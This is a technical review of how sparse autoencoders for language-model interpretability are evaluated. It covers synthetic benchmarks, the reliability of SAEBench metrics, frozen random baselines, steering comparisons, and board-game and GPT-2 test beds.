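A failure on a synthetic test counts against SAEs in general only if the test is easier than a real model in every respect that could have caused the failure. The equal-rate test of Korznikov and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because BatchTopK did far better once the firing rates were more realistic. The crowding in their generator may also have caused some of the failures.

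SynthSAEBench gives its features random directions. This makes it easier than a real model because related concepts don't cluster together, but harder than a large modern model because the features are more crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the overlap between features a reasonable match for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

That comparison uses the overlap between each feature and its closest neighbor. An SAE also has to cope with the combined interference from all the features that are active at the same time. Leaving out the bias, a reading along the direction of feature $i$ gives

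$$d_i \cdot a = c_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine similarity $d_i \cdot d_j$ between two random directions has mean zero and variance $1/D$. If about $k$ other features are active at similar strengths, the typical interference is therefore about $\sqrt{k/D}$ times the strength of one feature.

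For SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features and 768 dimensions, this is about 0.21. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and would reach the same level with 102 active features. The benchmark is harder than Gemma in this respect if Gemma has fewer active features than that, and easier if it has more. The rough estimates of the true L0 mentioned earlier fall on both sides of 102, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark meets the condition even for the model it was meant to resemble.

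This doubt applies most to the finding that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better but matched the true features less well as overlap increased. The effect could be weaker in a model with less overlap. However, Chanin had already found that these SAEs reconstruct language-model activations well and score poorly on SAEBench, which separately supports the finding.

The dictionary is also small, with one latent for every four features, so an SAE can do badly even if its design would work well with enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want the test to include this shortage because SAEs on language models also have too few latents.

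That is a fair reason, but the shortage could still be worse than in a real model. It depends on how much of a typical activation comes from features without a latent, which nobody knows for a language model. If SAEs trained on real models cover the common features better than the benchmark allows, the benchmark is too hard. Training SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same data would at least show how much of the error comes from the shortage.

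A design can also fail because of poor training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the starting threshold and other settings of their JumpReLU SAEs to suit the synthetic data. Someone who reused settings chosen for a language model might get much worse scores, and those scores would be weak evidence of how the design performs on the language model.

The toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* avoids most of these problems. The SAE succeeded at the correct L0 and failed when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered only L0, so crowding, a shortage of latents or a hidden flaw in the data can't explain the failure. But the toy model can't show that SAEs on language models use too low an L0. The researchers needed measurements on real models for that, and the standard tests there have faults too. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin found two of its metrics so unreliable at their usual settings that researchers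 should stop using them to evaluate SAEs.

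## How reliable are the tests on real language models?

Reviewers who ask for evidence from a real model usually get scores on proxy metrics. In 2026, Chanin measured how repeatable those scores are, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs with random parts score as well as fully trained ones. Both found problems, though some of the results are less damaging than they first appear.

### What SAEBench measures

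Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight metrics and ran them on more than 200 SAEs. They wanted to go beyond the usual comparison of reconstruction at a given L0, but they kept a version of it called loss recovered. To compute this, a researcher replaces the language model's activations with the SAE's copy and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token:

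$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. A perfect copy scores 1.

Five of the other metrics concern the general quality of the latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing to check their estimates of L0. This test trains a simple classifier on a few latents, often just one, to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French or a review is positive. The researcher picks the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets.

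In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The researcher copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

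Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as using gender to predict profession. The researcher sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and zeroing the latents raises the biased one to 69%, the score is 0.3.

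Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most for one class, measures the fall in accuracy of that class's classifier, and subtracts the average fall for the other classifiers. If accuracy falls by 8 percentage points for nurses and by an average of 3 for the other professions, the score is 0.05.

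The remaining two metrics measure feature absorption and how well an SAE can help remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model.

The wider set of metrics changed the ranking of designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK, but did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But their advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model represents the tested concepts too weakly. They also note that metrics based on labeled concepts examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents, because nobody has labels for most of what a language model represents.

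### Scoring one autoencoder five times

Chanin scored a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds. The seed affects details of the test, such as which latents it samples. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between the five scores is noise in the metric.

| Metric | Average score | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
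| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Variation is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their average. The last column shows the gap that noise alone would exceed only about 5% of the time if a researcher scored two equally good SAEs once each.

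TPP's percentage is high partly because its scores are close to zero, but the absolute noise is also a problem. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, nearly this SAE's entire score, for a single comparison to mean much. The original sparse probing test looks more stable, with a threshold of 0.035, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores fall within a narrow range, so many real differences may be smaller than that threshold.

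RAVEL's low variation is also a little misleading, because its two halves varied by 2.8% and 2.5% while their average varied by only 0.2%. When one half rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount, probably because a stronger edit also disturbs more of the other facts. The average is therefore much more reliable than either half.

Scoring each SAE five times and averaging the scores would cut these thresholds by more than half, but it would not help if the metric measured the wrong thing.

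### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should generally get better as it trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored each one at 28 checkpoints. Their scores for reconstruction, probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL all improved.

SCR and TPP scores often fell as the SAEs trained longer. When the test removed 50 or more latents, both scores fell for all four SAEs. With ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. A researcher who trusted SCR would have concluded that the longer-trained SAE was worse.

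A falling score does not by itself prove that a metric is broken, because training could improve most properties of an SAE and still make its concepts harder to separate. However, SCR and TPP also ranked the four SAEs differently depending on how many latents the test removed, and they did poorly in a separate check against known features. Chanin advises against both metrics because of these faults. The faults also weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, since two of their five wins on SAEBench were on SCR and TPP.

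### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Papers on SAEs often compare small changes to a design. To test whether the metrics can detect such changes, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each version three times and took several scores from each run.

For every metric, Chanin split the variation in scores into three parts: differences between versions, differences between runs of the same version, and changes between checkpoints within a run. The share due to the version is

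$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. (The 34 include the same test at different settings, such as SCR with 10 and with 50 latents.) Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and a fourth measures how many latents are still alive. The other three are RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five latents. So for close comparisons, researchers have to rely mostly on the kind of measure that SAEBench was meant to improve on.

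For nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three sets of training runs produced a different winner. This is a good reason not to trust a single run, but it is weaker evidence against those nine metrics than it may seem. If every winner were picked at random, about 13 metrics would show the same pattern.

The four versions may also be almost equally good, in which case they would be hard to separate even with a perfect metric. For SCR with 20 latents removed, 68% of the variation came from differences between runs of the same version. This variation counts as noise here, but some runs may have produced better SAEs than others. Either way, a researcher needs several training runs before attributing a small gain to a design change.

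The metrics are more reliable when the differences between SAEs are larger. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 among the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.08 among the four similar versions. SAEBench can therefore support a claim that two very different designs behave differently, but not most claims of small improvements.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A repeatable metric can still give a high score to an SAE that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues looked for this by fixing or restricting part of an SAE at random values and training the rest:

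- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent keeps a random direction. The SAE can learn only when each latent should fire.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns the directions and the firing thresholds.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

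They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL. If the metrics measured whether an SAE had learned the right features, the baselines should have scored much lower.

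These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The probing score belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the other two to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
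| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference, but with three training runs of each SAE, that doesn't show that the SAEs were equally good.

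The raw scores also make the gaps look smaller than they are, because a useless SAE would not score zero. On the same layer of Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues got a probing accuracy of 0.65 from individual entries of the raw activation, without an SAE. The Frozen Encoder does no better. In RAVEL, an edit that changed nothing would score 0 for making the change and 1 for leaving other facts alone, for an average of about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is only slightly higher. In the later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The baselines probably match the trained SAEs there because none of the SAEs could edit the facts.

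### Which half of the autoencoder does a metric test?

Another experiment by Chanin helps explain why a random decoder harms some scores so little. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, as described earlier, and left the encoder intact. Chanin also built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to give a similar L0.

| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | All random |
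|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, removing 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or automated interpretation, because both depend only on when latents fire. A Frozen Decoder SAE has a trained encoder, which makes its good probing score less surprising. The score does show that a latent can fire for a recognizable concept without having the direction the language model uses for that concept. Researchers often want that direction, for instance to change the model's behavior, and even the most reliable probing metric can't be used to check whether they have it.

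The result for editing is harder to dismiss, because RAVEL does depend on the decoder. But the baseline that matched the trained SAE on editing was the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,v,$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $v$. If $v$ is the direction of a true feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, when chance would give about 0.02.

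Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given feature is within the allowed distance of any starting direction is essentially zero. This rules out an exact match, but not a partial one that may be good enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found exactly the right directions.

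Chanin's fully random SAE scored below the trained one on all six metrics, and its 0.694 on automated interpretation is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". The metrics therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one. They distinguish a fully trained SAE from a half-trained one much less reliably, so a score such as 0.87 is hard to interpret on its own. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric. This would require three more training runs, but readers could see how much of a score depends on what the SAE learned.

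In a 2025 study, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs find features even in these models. This is likely in part because the text still has structure. A random transformer gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so a latent can respond to "Tuesday" even though the network has not learned what a weekday is. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the model does not use. Researchers could train a second SAE on a randomized copy of the model for comparison, just as they use frozen baselines for the SAE's own weights.

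### Comparisons with simple classifiers

Only a practical task on a real model can show whether an SAE is useful, and the results so far have mostly been negative.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognizing ungrammatical sentences. For each task, the researchers first chose among five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, by picking whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with classifiers built from 16 or 128 SAE latents added to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly.

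The results depended heavily on the baseline. When the researchers let the SAE classifiers use every token in a passage instead of only the last, the SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a good ordinary classifier that also used every token. A weak baseline may partly explain why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers on a single dataset.

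Tests on real text also revealed a fault that would be hard to anticipate when designing a synthetic data generator. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On a test set translated into French, its AUC was only 0.64. The latent responded mainly to the English words, which its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate.

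SAEs did have some success with bad data. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text helped reveal that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a classifier trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also reveal the mislabeling, so the SAE was not needed to find it.

It isn't clear how much these results show about whether SAEs find the right features. Logistic regression learns from the labels and can use everything in the activation, while an SAE loses some information in its reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage in this kind of task. They suggest repeating the test on a model whose features are known, such as one trained on a board game. Without such a test, losing to logistic regression shows that current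 SAEs are a poor choice for this task but doesn't explain why.

### Comparisons with simple ways of steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. To steer a model with an SAE, they added a multiple of one latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

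Their 500 concepts for each layer came from existing labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The table shows averages over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
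| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

Much of the gap in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using 144 labeled examples instead of its existing label, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a suitable latent, but the existing labels pointed to a different one. Detection in this benchmark may also be fairly easy, since counting words did almost as well. A language model wrote the passages that contain each concept, and probably used a predictable vocabulary, so even a benchmark on a real model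 can depend on partly artificial data.

Better labels did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for the linear classifier, which was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts does not necessarily change what the model writes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025 and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin, the team's findings on a safety-related detection task were consistent with both of these studies.

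### A partial reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since defended SAEs, arguing in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated them by relying on poor labels. They labeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

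With these latents, SAEs came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. That is reasonable if the question is how well SAEs represent concepts, but prompting is still an option for someone who just wants a poem about baseball.

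The improvement is large, but better labeling may not explain all of it. Wu and colleagues had also used labeled examples to choose latents, and their steering scores did not rise. Jørgensen and Hansen also used human-written posts and filtered for latents that steer well, and both may have helped. They tested only concepts for which they had found a good latent, while AxBench used concepts chosen beforehand. Their result is therefore good evidence that some latents steer well, but weaker evidence of how often an SAE will have such a latent for a concept that someone needs.

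## What lies between invented data and a full language model?

Labels for a real language model's concepts are incomplete and sometimes wrong, while the activations in a synthetic test come from a formula instead of a network. Semi-synthetic tests are a compromise between the two, and how much of the right answer the researcher knows varies a lot from one to another:

| Test | What the researcher knows | What training decides |
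|---|---|---|
| Chess and Othello models | What is on every square | How the network represents the board, and what else it represents |
| Completing a sentence with a name | Which names appear, and in what order | Everything about the network |
| Transformers with a known circuit | Which part of the network does each step | The directions inside each part |
| Tiny networks that compress generated data | Every feature and its direction | Which features the network keeps, and where their directions point |

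### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small transformers that predict the next move in a game. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million games between people. Both received only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the board position from their activations almost perfectly.

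The labels come from the rules of the game. Chess has 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs on these properties in two ways.

Coverage tests whether single latents track single properties. It takes the F1 score of the best latent for each property and averages over the set of properties $G$:

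$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\; g)$$

A latent counts as firing when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and the researchers use whichever fraction gives the best score.

Board reconstruction tests whether the latents together reveal the position. The researchers use 1,000 games to label each latent with every property it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict the board from the labels of the latents that fire and compute the F1 of that prediction.

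The two scores can differ widely. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so coverage for this property is 0.4. But whenever the knight is there, one of the four fires, so the reconstruction is perfect.

The best SAEs showed this pattern:

| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
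|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Many latents probably stand for arrangements of several pieces, which would give high precision and low recall.

The random network is a useful comparison because it passes on some structure from its input, as a random language model does, but has not been trained to work out where the pieces are. A good reconstruction score is therefore evidence that the SAE has found something the trained network learned.

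SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual scores, which were L0 and how well the network predicted moves from the SAE's copy of its activations. But the larger SAEs did better on both new scores, coverage and board reconstruction, as Karvonen and colleagues had expected.

### Othello in 2026

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2024 study covered only plain SAEs and Gated SAEs, an older variant that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applied the same scores to eight designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and SpaDE. Cao and colleagues chose SAEs with an L0 near 219 so that sparsity would not explain the differences. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The designs may not account for all of that range, because five of the SAEs came from the 2024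 study and Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activations.

They also noticed a quirk in the scoring code. It divides Othello coverage by 192 properties, counting "empty" as a third state of each square, but gives no credit for the 64 empty ones. The highest possible score is therefore 0.667. If the 2024 SAE scores came from the same code, the trained network's 0.52 is really 0.78 out of 1, and the random network's 0.27 is 0.41. (The linear probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so it must come from a different calculation.)

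A score of 0.41 is about what a useless latent that always fired would get. In an average position, each color holds roughly 27% of the squares, so for a typical property such a latent would have a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.42.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations could be used to detect illegal moves. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one and left the others unchanged, so they knew where the rules had been broken. After an illegal move, the activations tended to change less than usual from one move to the next. This signal distinguished illegal moves from legal ones with an AUC of 0.68 in the raw activations and about 0.75 in the latents of a Gated SAE. A linear probe trained on labeled examples reached 0.94. The SAE made violations easier to detect without labels, but the probe works better when labels are available.

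The board games in both studies are still very different from language. A board has a fixed list of squares and exact rules, but nobody has a similar list for the topics, tones and facts in ordinary text.

### One kind of sentence in GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 does this and found that three attributes matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

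Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, which serves as a standard for the SAEs. The direction for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They computed directions for the other attributes in the same way and approximated each activation as the overall average plus three directions, one per attribute.

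To change the answer from Mary to Alex, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Alex. They then checked whether GPT-2 predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted the real activation from a sentence about Alex.

An SAE may divide the same information differently, so they did not require its latents to match the three attributes. They edited each activation by changing two latents, chosen to bring it as close as possible to the real activation from the other sentence. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise make any edit by swapping out the whole activation.

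A poor result with one SAE design may be weak evidence about SAEs in general. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, plain SAEs controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. In June, the follow-up post *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reported that Gated SAEs came close, and in an update, TopK SAEs did better still in most cases. The 2025 version of the paper describes both as competitive with the supervised dictionary.

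The later SAEs had two advantages, however. They were trained only on sentences from this task, and the TopK SAEs used three latents per activation to match the three attributes. Nobody knows the right number for ordinary text. In the 2024 tests, researchers often had to change 32 or more latents in plain SAEs trained on ordinary web text to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen decoder directions.

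The supervised dictionary also helped explain a fault in the SAEs. In one part of GPT-2, the activations contain both names, and both affect the answer. The SAEs learned many latents for the name that appears once and few for the other, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary to weaken the name that appears once, the SAEs learned more latents for the other name. They call this imbalance feature occlusion and reproduced it in a toy model. The experiment changed one property of real activations and left the rest alone, which normally requires a synthetic data generator.

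Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the main limitations. They chose the attributes, the sentences all follow a template, and finding suitable attributes for a new task takes work. The test also covers only a tiny part of what GPT-2 can do.

### Transformers with a known circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, each to carry out a particular algorithm in a particular way, rather than looking for a task that researchers already understand. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a short program. The other follows a simplified version of GPT-2's method for the task with the names.

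A tool called Tracr can convert such programs directly into transformers, but most of the resulting weights are zero and the features don't overlap. Gupta and colleagues instead assigned each step of a program to a part of a new transformer, and trained the transformer to respond to interventions as the program would.

Suppose a program adds two numbers and then reports whether the sum is even. The transformer processes 2 + 3, but the researchers replace the activations of the part that holds the sum with those from 4 + 4. The answer should change from "odd" to "even". If they replace a part that has no step assigned to it, nothing should change. The loss penalizes failures of both kinds:

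$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the program and $N$ the network, and both receive the input $b$. In the first term, the values of a program variable $V$ and of the network part $\Pi(V)$ assigned to it come from another input $s$. In the second, only the value of an unassigned part $U$ comes from $s$, and the network should still give the correct answer $y_b$. A further term, not shown, trains the network to answer correctly without any intervention.

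Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the transformers to compare methods for finding circuits, which are the connected parts of a network that do a task. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, although an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown which was better.

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each transformer does only one task and has too few features. InterpBench therefore offers a way to build a test for SAEs, but no evidence about how well SAEs work. They suggest training transformers to contain many circuits, and assigning steps to directions instead of whole parts of the transformer. Checking an SAE's latents against a known answer would require the second change.

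Researchers also can't treat such a benchmark as a score to maximize. A network trained in the ordinary way may not have learned the expected algorithm, and forcing it to learn that algorithm may give it properties that ordinary networks don't have. InterpBench's transformers, for example, have unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every intervention test. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients and ACDC doesn't, so ACDC's win may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the transformers.

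### When do the learned directions settle?

Small trained networks are also useful for studying how SAEs train, because it is practical to train many SAEs on them for a long time. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Bright Liu used a transformer with 128 dimensions that does arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock.

Liu measured the mean nearest-latent similarity between SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. Even random dictionaries score above zero on this measure, so Liu worked out their expected score and used it as a baseline.

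Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. A researcher who stopped training at epoch 20 would have had directions that depended largely on the random initialization.

Resampling dead latents, a common way to revive them, raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made these SAEs look unusually consistent.

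Liu checked the result on three language models, Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. In one layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of every size reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training. These ratios can't be compared directly with 2.44, because the baseline is much lower in a space with 1,024 dimensions. The baseline would be about 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 latents, so the actual similarity would be roughly 0.5.

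A 2026 abstract, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also describes SAEs that seemed to have finished training while their directions matched barely more than chance. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement on when the latents fire took longer to improve.

The design of the SAE matters too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures agreement between training runs on Pythia-160M, using MCC to compare two SAEs with each other. At one dictionary size and an L0 of about 32, the results were:

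| Design | Explained variance | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The design with the best reconstruction was the least reproducible, and the one with the worst was the most.

But reproducible latents can still be wrong. Hedging lowers the loss, so SAEs may learn the same mixtures of features whatever their starting point. Here, Matryoshka SAEs agreed with one another less than plain SAEs did, yet their latents matched the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that latents match the network's features, though low agreement is still a good reason to distrust individual latents.

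### Matching directions that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether a latent with the right direction also has the right effect. It uses a tiny network that compresses 32 generated features into eight dimensions and rebuilds them. Each feature is absent 95% of the time, and the loss weights errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. The network kept 22 features and dropped ten. It learned the feature directions during training, but Bal could read them from its weights.

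Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. One SAE used four latents at a time and recovered the features well. The other used 13 and was a deliberately poor example. Bal then turned on one feature at a time, set its matched latent to zero, and compared the change in the network's output for that feature with the change for the others. In a second test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

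In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature appeared alone, so removing them had no effect. In the good SAE, this was true of two of the 22.

Bal describes the first figure, 17 of 22, as up to 77% of the features that pass the usual bar for recovery, a similarity of 0.90. This is misleading because some of the 22 did not pass. Bal mentions only one of the 17 as having passed, with a similarity of 0.92. A second run gives more meaningful figures. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed, and three of those had latents that never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed, and two had latents that never fired.

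In the second run, 18 of the 22 features passed for the poor SAE. In earlier runs with the same settings, only about 11% had passed on average, or two or three features. Bal attributes the changed counts to a switch to fully repeatable training, but this increase is far larger than the variation between the earlier runs.

The failures in the second run occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. One latent lay along their shared line. It fired every time feature 1 appeared but never for feature 8, because latents can't be negative. The matching score uses an absolute value, so the latent still counted as an almost perfect match for both features.

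This is partly a fault in the score. Keeping the sign or matching latents to features one to one would have exposed the problem. Bal tested only the closest match, so another of the 128 latents may have responded to feature 8. The latent's direction was still useful for steering, because pushing the activation in the opposite direction raised the output for feature 8.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, each defined by eight sentences that contain it and eight that don't. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity above 0.5. One of those latents never fired for its concept, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

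This is a small study by one researcher, with 22 features and a single run of each SAE in the final version. Its most useful result is that it's worth checking whether a matched latent ever fires, even when the similarity is nearly 1. The check takes almost no computation.

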